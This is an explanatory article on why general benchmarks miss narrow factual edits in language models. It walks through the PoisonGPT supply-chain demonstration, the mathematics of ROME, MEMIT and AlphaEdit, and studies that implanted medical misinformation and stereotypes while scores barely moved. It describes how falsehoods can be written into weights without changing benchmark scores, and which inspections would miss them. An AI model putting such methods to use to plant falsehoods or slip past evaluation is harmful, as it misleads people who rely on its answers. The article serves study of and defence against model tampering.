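# Why General Benchmark Scores Fail to Reveal Narrow Factual Edits and Implanted Falsehoods

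## The PoisonGPT demonstration and what a benchmark score measures

A language model is a program that continues text. Its answers to factual questions come from its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can alter them so that the model gives a false answer about one chosen fact but still answers most other questions as before. This change is called a factual edit. The resulting false claim is an implanted falsehood, a term that also covers false claims a model has been trained to make. People choosing a model tend to rely on general benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions on many subjects that yield one average score, but an average over thousands of questions is unlikely to reveal that one answer has changed.

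In July 2023, Mithril Security, a company preparing a product to certify the origin of AI models, demonstrated the problem by editing GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. Huynh and Hardouin give the whole instruction in *PoisonGPT*, the company's account of the exercise: a sentence frame ("The ... was"), a subject ("first man who landed on the moon") and a new ending ("Yuri Gagarin"). The company gave this instruction to ROME, a published algorithm that rewrites one association by changing one of the model's weight matrices. It then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, under the name "EleuterAI", the original developer's name without its "h".

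The impersonation was the weaker part of the attack, because Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload under the real name, so a victim would have had to mistype or misread it. According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), the fake page warned visitors that it was not the real EleutherAI, but not that the model would give false information. People had downloaded the model more than 40 times by the time Hugging Face disabled the page. Daniel Huynh, Mithril Security's chief executive, thought that most of them knew what they were getting. A copy remains on the site under the company's own name, as Mithril Security's *gpt-j-6B* (2023), with an upload date of 2 July 2023. In March 2026 its file list still showed the label "Safe" beside most of the files. The label comes from a scan for dangerous code, which does not detect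 false answers such as the one about the moon.

### What the ToxiGen result shows

The only evidence that the edit would escape notice is one comparison. Huynh and Hardouin ran the original and edited models on the ToxiGen benchmark and reported a 0.1% difference in accuracy, the share of items a model gets right. They concluded that the two models perform equally well, and that a site that accepted the original because of its score would also have accepted the edited one.

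*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) presents 274,186 machine-written statements about 13 minority groups, half of them hateful and half harmless, intended to improve software that detects hate speech. About 98% of the statements contain no slurs or swearwords, so a detector cannot rely on vocabulary alone. According to the evaluation software's documentation, the task is to label a text as hateful or not hateful. This does not test knowledge of history or space flight, so a model could lose everything it had learned about the Apollo programme and keep its score. The comparison shows that the edit did not noticeably disturb one unrelated skill.

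Even that finding is thin. TrustyAI's *Toxicity Measurement*, a tutorial for the same software, prints a ToxiGen accuracy of 0.41702 for GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model. That figure is 392 right answers out of 940, and *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) also lists the test at 940 items. One answer is therefore worth about 0.106 percentage points, and if Mithril Security used the same 940 items, a gap of 0.1% probably means that the two models' totals differed by a single answer. The standard error in the tutorial, a measure of how far a score would vary by chance with a different draw of items, is 1.6 points, some fifteen times as large. An accuracy of 41.7% is also worse than a coin toss would be expected to achieve on a yes-or-no question. Huynh and Hardouin give only the difference and neither of the two scores, so it is unclear how well GPT-J-6B could do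 the task in the first place. If it was mostly guessing, an edit had little skill to damage. (The tutorial misreads the figure as a measure of how toxic the model's own writing is, which is an easy mistake to make from the benchmark's name.)

Huynh and Hardouin report no test of knowledge. They write that the edited model works accurately on every prompt except the target, but their only support besides ToxiGen is a chat demonstration in which one other question got a correct-looking reply. The post's subtitle still describes the model as "undetected by standard benchmarks", although ToxiGen is the only benchmark they report. Later accounts repeated or enlarged this claim. SC Media's *Inside an AI supply chain meltdown* says that the model "passed benchmarks". OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, an entry in a list of security risks for language-model applications, describes PoisonGPT as "bypassing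 Hugging Face safety features", although Huynh and Hardouin only ask the reader to imagine a site that tests models before accepting them. PromptRiskDB, which reproduces a case record from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, states, on the basis of the 0.1%, that the altered model is as effective as the original and hard to detect. MITRE, the research organisation behind the catalogue, was more careful when it announced the case. MITRE (2023) described a demonstration of how to make a model return false facts and made no claim about benchmarks.

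Mithril Security's post also promotes a product, twice inviting readers to join the waiting list for AICert, a tool meant to give cryptographic proof that a model came from particular data and code. Vice called the exercise a promotional stunt. A Hugging Face spokeswoman described its framing as an advertisement, but conceded that current methods of examining models can miss critical aspects of their behaviour. The company's claim may still be true. Researchers who later ran knowledge benchmarks on altered models mostly found small changes in scores, and PoisonGPT's scores may well have changed just as little, but the company did not publish the test that would have shown this.

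### Weights, activations and the next token

Knowing how a model produces an answer helps explain what a knowledge benchmark would have measured. The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes the next steps. The model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the software picks one (often the most probable), adds it to the text, and runs the model again. After the words "The first man who landed on the moon was", the unaltered model should give most of the probability to the beginning of "Neil Armstrong". The edit moves that probability to the beginning of "Yuri Gagarin".

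To calculate the probabilities, the model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the lists by large matrices and mixes in information from the other tokens. The numbers in the matrices are the weights, which stay the same whatever the user types. The lists passed from layer to layer are called hidden activations and are different for every input. The documentation page *GPT-J 6B* lists 6,053,381,344 weights, 28 layers and activations 4,096 numbers long for GPT-J-6B. The weight file contains only numbers, with no entry for the moon landing, so OWASP warns that inspecting a model's files offers little assurance.

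Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen body of text, usually to make it better at a particular job such as legal writing. It adjusts the existing weights or adds a small file of extra ones.

### From probabilities to a score

Grading free text is difficult because a correct answer can take many forms. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) points out that the best automatic tools for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing are the very models being tested. The most common workaround is multiple choice, where a program can check the answer mechanically.

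The standard example is MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding. For *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues had students collect 15,908 questions from freely available online sources, including practice questions for the American medical licensing examination and for graduate school admission. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, with at least 100 test questions in each. Hendrycks and colleagues set some aside as worked examples and for tuning, which left 14,079 for the test. Each question has four options. The prompt gives the question and options and ends with "Answer:". The model's answer is whichever of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest probability as the next token, and the score is the percentage of correct answers.

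Random guessing on MMLU earns 25%. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9% in 2020, compared with an estimated 89.8% for human experts. By 2026, top scores had passed 91%, according to Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026), and many evaluators have moved to harder successors such as MMLU-Pro, which offers ten options per question.

A score of this kind depends heavily on how the test is run, which the headline figure leaves out. When Hugging Face ran three programs meant to compute MMLU, the 65-billion-weight LLaMA model scored 48.8% with one and 63.7% with another. Biderman and colleagues changed only the prompt style on a different test, a set of school science questions, and one model's score rose from 50.1% to 72.4%. A published score is therefore a poor baseline for someone checking a download, because a gap of several points between it and their own result may come only from the software.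 A sound comparison requires running the original and the suspect copy in exactly the same way. Mithril Security did this, but its choice of test was weak.

The company might not have learned much from a knowledge benchmark either. GPT-NeoX-20B, a model from the same developer with more than three times as many weights, scored between 25.6% and 33.3% on MMLU in Hugging Face's comparison. A smaller model would probably have scored close to chance, so its score could not have fallen much even if it had lost knowledge.

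People nonetheless use such scores to decide what to download. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* reports that its public ranking of open models had drawn more than 2 million visitors in ten months and covered over 7,500 models. The site has since archived that ranking. According to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026), scores on MMLU-Pro and other tests now appear on each model's own page, where anyone may submit a result and the model's owner may hide it. Hugging Face's *Evaluate on the Hub* adds that the scores in a model's description often come from its author. An uploader who had implanted one falsehood would not need to hide or invent a score, because the real one would not reveal the edit.

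### Two ways to implant a falsehood

Mithril Security computed a change and wrote it directly into the weights. This method needs a copy of the weights and a description of the fact, but no new training text, and it can change as little as one matrix. The alternative is to train the model on text in which the false claim is true, which typically changes a great many weights at once. Someone can do this by fine-tuning a finished model. Synthetic document fine-tuning, for instance, uses machine-written documents that all assume the chosen claim. It can also happen before release, if planted text gets into the developer's training data. OWASP lists both poisoned data and direct tampering as sources of compromised models. Poisoning may take less text than people once supposed. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that an attacker does not need to control a fixed percentage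 of the training data, although its experiments concerned hidden triggers, not false facts. The method matters to anyone looking for the falsehood afterwards, because a clean original exists if someone edited or fine-tuned a published model, but not if the falsehood was in the original training data.

### What an inspector has to work with

With a reference model, a trusted and unaltered copy of the model under inspection, it is easy to check whether anyone has changed the weights. OWASP recommends comparing file hashes, short fingerprints that change if any part of a file changes. A user who had compared the hashes of the "EleuterAI" model with those of the real EleutherAI files would have found the mismatch at once. However, a mismatch does not reveal the purpose of the change, and fine-tuned, compressed and converted copies all differ from their originals for innocent reasons. The original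 is also hard to verify. Huynh and Hardouin stress that nobody can currently tie a set of weights to the data and code behind it, and that repeating the training to check would be too expensive and, because of randomness in the hardware, would not reproduce the same weights.

An inspector who suspects that a particular fact has been altered can run a targeted check by asking the model about that fact. For PoisonGPT, a single question was enough to reveal the edit. Without a suspected fact, the inspector can only run untargeted checks, which are tests of factual accuracy with questions chosen without knowing which fact may have been altered.

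Anyone who holds a model's weights can read the probability of any answer and record the activations behind it, but a customer using a company's interface may see only the text the model returns. Biderman and colleagues note that many such interfaces withhold the probabilities. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) explains that its researchers stopped scoring MMLU from probabilities for this reason and now read the letter the model writes.

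| Reference model | Suspected fact | Holding the weights | Seeing only answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Compare the files; ask both models about the fact | Ask both models about the fact |
| Yes | No | Compare the files; study where they differ | Put many questions to both models and look for disagreements |
| No | Yes | Ask about the fact; examine the activations it produces | Ask about the fact in many forms |
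| No | No | Search weights and activations for signs of tampering | General benchmarks and untargeted checks |

Huynh and Hardouin imagine a school that downloads their model to teach history. The school would have the weights and could find the real GPT-J-6B with one search, but only someone who had noticed the missing "h" would have a reason to look for it. The school would also have no particular fact to suspect. A teacher trying out the chatbot might ask about the moon landing because it is famous. If the company had chosen an obscure treaty instead, probably no one would have asked about it until a student did.

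## How a rank-one edit changes one fact

Mithril Security edited GPT-J with an algorithm called ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to test a theory about where a language model stores facts, and they describe it as a research tool for changing one fact at a time. The method works the same way whether the new fact is true or false. Researchers often test it on false facts because a model is unlikely to have learned from its training text that, for example, the Louvre is in Rome, so the new answer must come from the edit.

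The method treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. In "The Space Needle is in Seattle", the subject is the Space Needle, the relation is being in a city, and the object is Seattle. Given a prompt containing the subject and relation, the model predicts the object as the next words. An edit keeps the subject and relation but changes the object, as when PoisonGPT's edit replaced Neil Armstrong with Yuri Gagarin.

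### Causal tracing

Before editing a model, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find which of its hidden activations matter when it recalls a fact. The method runs the same prompt through the model several times. In the clean run, the model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the software records every activation. In the corrupted run, the software adds random noise to the numbers that represent the subject, which obscures the subject and lowers the probability of "Seattle". The software then repeats the corrupted run with one activation restored from the clean run, at one token and one layer. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that activation carried information needed for the prediction. Repeating this for every token and layer maps where the information is located.

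Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-weight model, already completed correctly. The right answer's average probability fell from 27.0% in the clean run to 8.5% in the corrupted run. Restoring a single activation, at the last token of the subject's name in the 15th of the model's 48 layers, raised it by 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss.

Each layer of the model has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. At the subject's last token, restoring the feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject once the model has processed its whole name, and that attention later carries the result to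 the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word. The figures are averages, and some facts do not fit the pattern. When the model predicted the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, for instance, the word "Mitsubishi" mattered and "Electric" hardly did.

### Keys, values and the update

A feed-forward network multiplies a token's activation by one matrix to get a longer list of numbers, passes that list through a fixed function that suppresses negative numbers, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, W. The model then adds the output to the token's activation. ROME changes only the matrix W in one layer.

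It treats the list that goes into W as a key and the list that comes out as a value. W then works like a lookup table, in which the key for "Space Needle" produces a value encoding what the model associates with the Space Needle. However, W uses the same grid of numbers for every key instead of a separate entry for each subject, and similar keys tend to produce similar values. An edit takes three steps.

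1. Find the key, k. The software runs the model on the subject's name after 50 short random openings, records the input to W at the name's last token each time, and takes the average. The openings make the key less dependent on any one context.
2. Find the new value, v. With the weights left alone, the software searches for a list of numbers that makes the model complete the prompt with the new object when it replaces the feed-forward output at that token. The search also penalises any change in how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the Space Needle remains a tower after it moves to Paris.
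3. Change W so that k brings out v.

The last step needs no training, because a formula gives the new matrix directly:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

- W is the original matrix and W′ is the edited one.
- k is the key of the edited subject and v is the value it should now bring out. Wk is the value it brought out before, so v − Wk is the change that the edit has to make.
- C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys already in use. Nobody can list all of these, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text. It records which numbers in a key tend to be large, and which tend to be large together. C⁻¹ is its inverse.
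- The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row.
- Λ is a column as long as v. It is the required change, v − Wk, divided by a single number.

Multiplying the column Λ by the row (C⁻¹k)ᵀ produces a matrix of the same shape as W, in which every row is a multiple of (C⁻¹k)ᵀ. Such a matrix has rank one, which gives the method its name. The edit may change nearly every number in W slightly, but the column and the row fully describe the change.

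The formula solves a standard least-squares problem. Let V be the values that belong to the existing keys K. Of all the matrices that turn k into exactly v, W′ keeps the outputs for K closest to V, measured by the sum of the squared differences. Solving for that minimum gives (W′ − W)C = Λkᵀ, which rearranges to the update, and the requirement W′k = v fixes Λ. Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀk. The factor (C⁻¹k)ᵀk cancels the divisor in Λ, which leaves Wk + (v − Wk) = v.

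### Why the change stays narrow

The formula also gives the effect on every other key. For any key q:

W′q = Wq + (v − Wk) × ((C⁻¹k)ᵀq / (C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The fraction at the end is a single number, the share of the full change that reaches q. In the simplest case, all keys have the same length and C is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere), so C⁻¹ drops out. The fraction is then the cosine of the angle between q and k, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

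Suppose that keys have only two numbers, that k is (1, 0), and that the edit must shift the output for k by (2, −4). A paraphrase with the key (0.9, 0.44) has a cosine of 0.9 with k, so its output shifts by (1.8, −3.6), or 90% of the full change. An unrelated subject with the key (0.05, 1.00) has a cosine of 0.05, so its output shifts by (0.1, −0.2), or 5%. The paraphrase will very likely get the new answer, but a 5% shift will rarely be enough to change the top-ranked word. Because the shift is proportional to a key's cosine with k, the edit is narrow without any extra step to protect unrelated answers.

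For real keys, C is not the identity matrix, and the fraction measures similarity after a rescaling that discounts whatever keys commonly share. *Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured this rescaled similarity in LLaMA-2, using 100 records. Renaming the subject or shuffling its tokens generally cut the similarity from 1.0 to below 0.4, and sometimes to the level of a randomly chosen key. Adding 512 tokens of unrelated text left it anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9. An edit that moved Slovenia from Europe to Antarctica often failed when the prompt said "Republic of Slovenia". Some different subjects, such as Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant, had overlapping keys. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise describes edited facts as fragile and dependent on the prompt.

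The 90% in the toy case therefore applies to a paraphrase that keeps the subject's name and changes the words around it. Models of this kind read from left to right, so the activation at "Needle" cannot depend on what comes after it. "The Space Needle is in" and "The Space Needle stands in the city of" produce the same key. A question that describes the subject in other words may produce a very different key, and the model may still give the old answer.

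The model may also still give the old answer when a prompt states the fact in reverse. Meng and colleagues point out that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" require two separate edits. PoisonGPT's edit was keyed to the phrase about the first man on the moon, so it may well not have changed how the model completes sentences beginning "Neil Armstrong".

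### CounterFact and the three measures

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false facts to implant, to test how well edits work. One record changes the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux, a French actress, from French to English. Each record also has two rephrased prompts, ten prompts about neighbouring subjects, and three openings from which the model can write longer text. Neighbouring subjects are those that share the original true answer, such as Montesquieu, whose native language was also French.

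The main scores compare the probabilities the model assigns to the true object and the false one. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the false object is more probable on the prompt used for the edit. The paraphrase score is the same share on rephrased prompts. The neighbourhood score is the share of prompts about neighbouring subjects on which the true object is still more probable.

Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues (2023) call these ideas reliability, generality and locality in *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks*. Locality is the degree to which an edit leaves the model's answers to unrelated questions unchanged. Under the survey's formal definition, a perfectly local edit changes the model's output only for the edited input and its variants. No test can cover every input, so a locality score depends on which unrelated questions the tester chose.

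In 2022, Meng and colleagues reported the following percentages for GPT-J on 2,000 CounterFact records.

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited GPT-J | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| MEND (a second network predicts the weight changes) | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 |
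| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Plain fine-tuning on the false statement taught the model the falsehood thoroughly but also spread it to nearly every neighbour. Limiting the size of the weight changes protected the neighbours, but the model then repeated the falsehood for only about half of the paraphrases. ROME was the only method that did well on all three measures. Its paraphrase score somewhat overstates its success, because CounterFact's paraphrases repeat the subject's name word for word, which leaves the key almost unchanged. Its neighbourhood score was four points below the unedited model's, so it disturbed some related facts.

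A test detects much more disturbance when its questions are close to the edited fact. Meng and colleagues also tested GPT-2 XL on zsRE, a question-answering test that checked for side effects using randomly drawn facts. The unedited model got 24.2% of these right, and models edited by seven different methods got between 23.2% (plain fine-tuning) and 24.9%. On CounterFact, plain fine-tuning cut GPT-2 XL's neighbourhood score from 78.1% to 40.4%. Meng and colleagues concluded that randomly chosen facts are not a sensitive measure of damage, because an edit is most likely to affect related subjects. A general benchmark draws its questions from an even wider range than zsRE does.

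Mazzia and colleagues propose measuring locality by "drawdown", the proportion of its accuracy on a test set that a model loses through editing. If the test set is a general benchmark, an edit that leaves the score unchanged has zero drawdown, the best possible result. Developers of editing methods therefore try to keep benchmark scores unchanged, usually because they want to correct outdated facts without breaking anything else, but an unchanged score would also let an implanted falsehood go undetected.

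### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME fits one key exactly, but it works poorly when applied repeatedly to the same model. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) reports that after 10,000 successive ROME edits, GPT-J gave the new answer for only 21.0% of the edited facts, and its accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 27.0% to 0.9%.

The paper's alternative, MEMIT, makes many edits in one calculation. It drops the requirement that each new key produce exactly its new value. It looks instead for the matrix with the smallest total squared error over the old keys and the new ones together. The change to W is:

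Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the keys of all the facts to be edited, and R holds the change in output that each fact needs. C₀ corresponds to C in ROME, multiplied by a weight that the user chooses. A larger weight protects existing knowledge better but makes the new facts less exact. MEMIT also divides the edit among several layers (the third to the eighth in GPT-J), so that no single matrix has to change much. After 10,000 edits with MEMIT, GPT-J gave the new answer for 96.7% of the edited facts and answered 26.6% of the unrelated questions correctly, almost the same as before.

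In MEMIT, protecting old knowledge and adding new facts still compete within one sum. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) removes this competition by restricting the directions in which an edit may change the matrix W. It collects keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts into a matrix K₀ and finds the directions in which none of those keys extends, called the null space. It then multiplies the change to W, written Δ, by a projection matrix P that keeps only those directions. This makes ΔPK₀ = 0, so (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀, and every key in the sample retrieves exactly the same value as before, however large the edit.

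Suppose each key has three numbers, all the protected keys have a zero in the third place, and the subject to be edited has the key (0.9, 0, 0.44). A protected key of (0.9, 0.44, 0) has a cosine of about 0.81 with the subject's key, so ROME's formula, with C as the identity, would shift the protected key by about 81% of the intended change. AlphaEdit may use only the third place, where the protected key has a zero, so that key doesn't shift. But the edit then has to get its whole effect from the 0.44, so it must be more than twice as strong, and an unprotected key of (0, 0, 1) would shift by about 2.3 times the intended change.

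ROME and MEMIT also try to limit side effects, but AlphaEdit requires every edit to leave the model's behaviour unchanged on a broad sample of ordinary knowledge. Most general benchmarks also test ordinary knowledge across many subjects, so an edit that meets this requirement is unlikely to change their scores.

The guarantee is weaker in practice than in theory. Few directions are completely unused by the keys, so Fang and colleagues treat a direction as free if the sampled keys barely use it. The sample also covers only part of what a model knows. In their test of 2,000 edits to GPT-J, made in batches of 100, the neighbourhood score was 75.5% after AlphaEdit, 63.6% after MEMIT and 52.1% after ROME, compared with 83.1% for the unedited model. Choosing at random between the true and false objects would score 50%. On the newer model Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit lowered the score from 89.5% to 67.9%.

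Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated these tests and got nearly the same figures. They also found that the method barely works on two other models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, and suspect that the design of these models breaks its assumptions. Gemma-2, for instance, rescales the output of each feed-forward network before adding it to the rest, so a change in W does not carry through in the expected proportion. On the models where AlphaEdit worked, its protection weakened at around 5,000 edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that neighbourhood scores fall steadily as ROME or MEMIT edits accumulate, and that enough edits can ruin a model. Implanting one falsehood takes only one edit, and all three methods do far less damage at that scale.

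### When the new answer spreads

Even a single edit can affect unrelated text in a way that CounterFact does not measure. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) used ROME to edit a small version of GPT-2 so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre and then continued with the unrelated words "Obama was born in", the edited model completed the sentence with "Rome". Mentioning the Louvre also raised the model's scores for related words such as "Vatican". They call such edits "loud facts".

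CounterFact+ tests whether an edit to one fact affects others by putting the implanted statement in front of each neighbourhood prompt. "The native language of Montesquieu is" becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". Reading a false sentence first can mislead even an unedited model, and unedited GPT-J's neighbourhood score fell from 83% to 63%. After a ROME edit it fell from 79% to 33%, and after a MEMIT edit from 82% to 40%. GPT-2 XL's score fell further, from 76% to 14% after a ROME edit, compared with 78% to 52% when unedited. On the ordinary CounterFact prompts, the edited models had scored within four points of the unedited ones.

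ROME's choice of key probably explains much of why editing one fact also affects other statements about the same subject. The key comes from the subject's last token, before the sentence has stated a relation. An edit to a fact about the Louvre therefore adds the same shift to the Louvre's activations whether the rest of the sentence is about its location, its architect or something else, and attention can carry that shift to any later word. ROME penalizes changes to the model's predictions after "[subject] is a", but this limits the effect for only one kind of sentence.

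Loud facts give an inspector something to look for, but both ways of measuring them need information the inspector may not have. CounterFact+ requires the name of the edited subject because its prompts mention it. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also introduced a measure that compares all of the edited model's next-word probabilities with the original's. It can detect changes in the probability of words nobody thought to check, such as "Vatican", but it requires the original model. A general benchmark would detect a loud fact only if some of its questions mentioned the subject, and few benchmark questions contain the words "first man who landed on the moon".

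### Does causal tracing find where facts are stored?

Causal tracing linked factual recall to feed-forward networks in the middle layers, and in GPT-2 XL, ROME's edits worked best on average in the same region, at the subject's last token. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that facts are stored there.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits work best in the layers where causal tracing gives the strongest results, as they should if tracing finds where a fact is stored. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, traced each one, and edited it with ROME at nine different layers. They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing strength and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13),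 and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Many facts seemed to be stored in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet ROME could change them by editing layer 6. Its average success was above 96% at every layer they tried except the last.

Hase and colleagues looked for a version of the task in which tracing would help. They tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and making the model give the right answer despite noise added to the subject, which closely imitates causal tracing. Only the last showed a clear link, and even there tracing explained just 3% more of the variation in editing success. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and some happen to, so an edit in one layer can override what the model has gathered in others. Meng and colleagues had proposed something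 similar, that any of the middle layers could store any fact.

Hase and colleagues credit causal tracing with showing the importance of the subject's last token, which is still where ROME works best. But they argue that tracing shows where information about a fact passes through the model, while an editor needs to know where a change will take effect. Their experiments covered short English prompts and two models no larger than GPT-J, so larger models could behave differently.

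Later work has mostly added to the doubts. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced one fact, that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, with three wordings of the prompt. The trace pointed to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording. Tests with more facts tended to point to a similar region of the model but did not reliably identify a single layer.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested whether a successful edit shows where a model stores information. They studied truthfulness in general, not single facts, and changed attention heads, the separate units that make up attention. Changing 16 heads that a standard technique had linked to truthfulness made a model about as truthful as training all of its heads did, but changing 16 random heads often worked just as well. When they changed 24 random heads one at a time, five were each enough on their own. A successful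 edit at some location is therefore weak evidence that the model stored anything there beforehand.

The claim that feed-forward networks in the middle layers play a large part in recalling facts, on average, has held up reasonably well, but the claim that causal tracing can find the layer that holds a particular fact has not. If an inspector has the model's weights and traces a suspected fact, the altered matrix may well be in a different layer from the one the trace picks out, because ROME can write its change into almost any layer.

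## What happened to scores when falsehoods were implanted

Mithril Security ran only one benchmark, a test of recognising hate speech. Other researchers have since implanted false or harmful content in language models and measured a wider range of scores. When they edited a single fact, accuracy on general tests changed by at most a little over one point. When they trained a model further on false text, some scores fell by several points, in one case by eight, but most of the largest falls came from the extra training itself and would have happened with true text too.

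That conclusion depends on which model the researchers used for comparison. A matched control, a model given the same training but with true statements in place of the false ones, shows the effect of the falsehood itself better than the original model does. A buyer can often get the original model but will almost never have a matched control.

### One false claim at a time

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, tried out editing methods as attacks on five open models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They collected common misinformation, such as "Vaccines contain microchips", and obscure misinformation, such as the claim that bone-forming cells impede the coating of nerve fibres. They implanted the claims with ROME and by fine-tuning a single layer. (A third method put the false statement into the prompt and left the weights alone, so it was not a factual edit.)

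On Llama 3 8B, ROME made the model give the false answer to 90% of standard questions about the common claims, 70% of rephrased questions, and 72% of questions that used the claim in another form, such as asking what immunizations contain. For the obscure claims, the figures were 52%, 47% and 29%. Results varied between models. On Alpaca 7B, ROME succeeded with only 45% of the common claims.

Chen and colleagues then gave Llama 3 8B four general tests, before editing and after each of five separate edits, and averaged the five post-edit results. BoolQ and Natural Questions ask factual questions, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and the fourth test asks whether one sentence follows from another. After ROME implanted a false claim, accuracy fell from 62.40% to 61.12% on BoolQ, from 35.81% to 35.24% on Natural Questions, and by 0.04 points on each of the other two tests. Fine-tuning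 one layer changed no score by more than 0.61 points.

Using ROME to correct the model's mistakes lowered its BoolQ score further, to 59.92%. A buyer who noticed a small drop could not have told from it whether someone had planted an error or fixed one.

The tests were not very sensitive, though. The accuracies on BoolQ, GSM8K and the sentence test are all consistent with sets of 500 questions, which would make the drop on BoolQ about six questions. An accuracy of 62% on yes-or-no questions is also not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. The 99.6% on GSM8K is strikingly high for a model of this size, so the marking may have been lenient.

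In the same paper, a single edit did change scores on one benchmark. Chen and colleagues implanted one stereotyped sentence at a time, such as one saying that the poor performer in mathematics is female, and scores on the four general tests again barely changed. They also ran BBQ, a social bias test that counts how often a model gives a prejudiced answer when the right answer is that nobody can tell. After a ROME edit about gender, the share of biased answers rose from 63.8% to 86.4% on questions about gender and from 29.6% to 51.1% on questions about race. The implanted sentence was a generalisation about women, and many BBQ questions concern women, so the edit overlapped with the benchmark far more than a single false fact would.

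### Medical facts and unchanged perplexity

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, used rank-one edits to implant 1,025 false biomedical facts. One was that insulin treats low blood sugar. Insulin treats high blood sugar, and giving it to someone whose level is already low can be fatal. They edited Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Meditron 7B, a medical model derived from Llama 2, and each edit changed roughly 1% of the model's weights. A doctor checked 50 of the entries and found 47 consistent with the intended false statement.

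Han and colleagues concluded that the attack left general performance intact, but their evidence was perplexity, not accuracy. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. The software records the probability, p, that the model gave to each of the text's N tokens, and calculates:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p)

Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 8 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

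*Medical Foundation Models are Susceptible to Targeted Misinformation Attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2023), the earlier preprint of the same work, reports results for 1,038 facts. Before the edits, GPT-J assigned a higher probability to the false completion than to the true one in 2.4% of cases. Afterwards it did so in 99.7%, and in 95.0% when the prompt was rephrased. GPT-J's perplexity was 7.82 both before and after the edits. For three sizes of GPT-2, perplexity rose by 0.01, for example from 14.79 to 14.80 for the largest.

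These figures are good evidence that the edits did not damage the models' command of language. They are weaker evidence about knowledge, because perplexity measures how well a model predicts every token in a passage, including ordinary words that any fluent model predicts well, and the model doesn't have to answer any questions. A perplexity test could therefore miss a loss that a test of medical knowledge would detect.

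In their 2024 paper, Han and colleagues wrote 1,048 false statements related to the content of questions in the style of the United States medical licensing examination, and implanted them in Llama 3 8B. The altered model gave a different answer from the original on 36.0% of the questions. This figure is not a general score, because the falsehoods were aimed at the questions in the test and the figure counts all changed answers, whether right or wrong. An attacker who chose a fact without looking at the examination would have no reason to expect such an effect.

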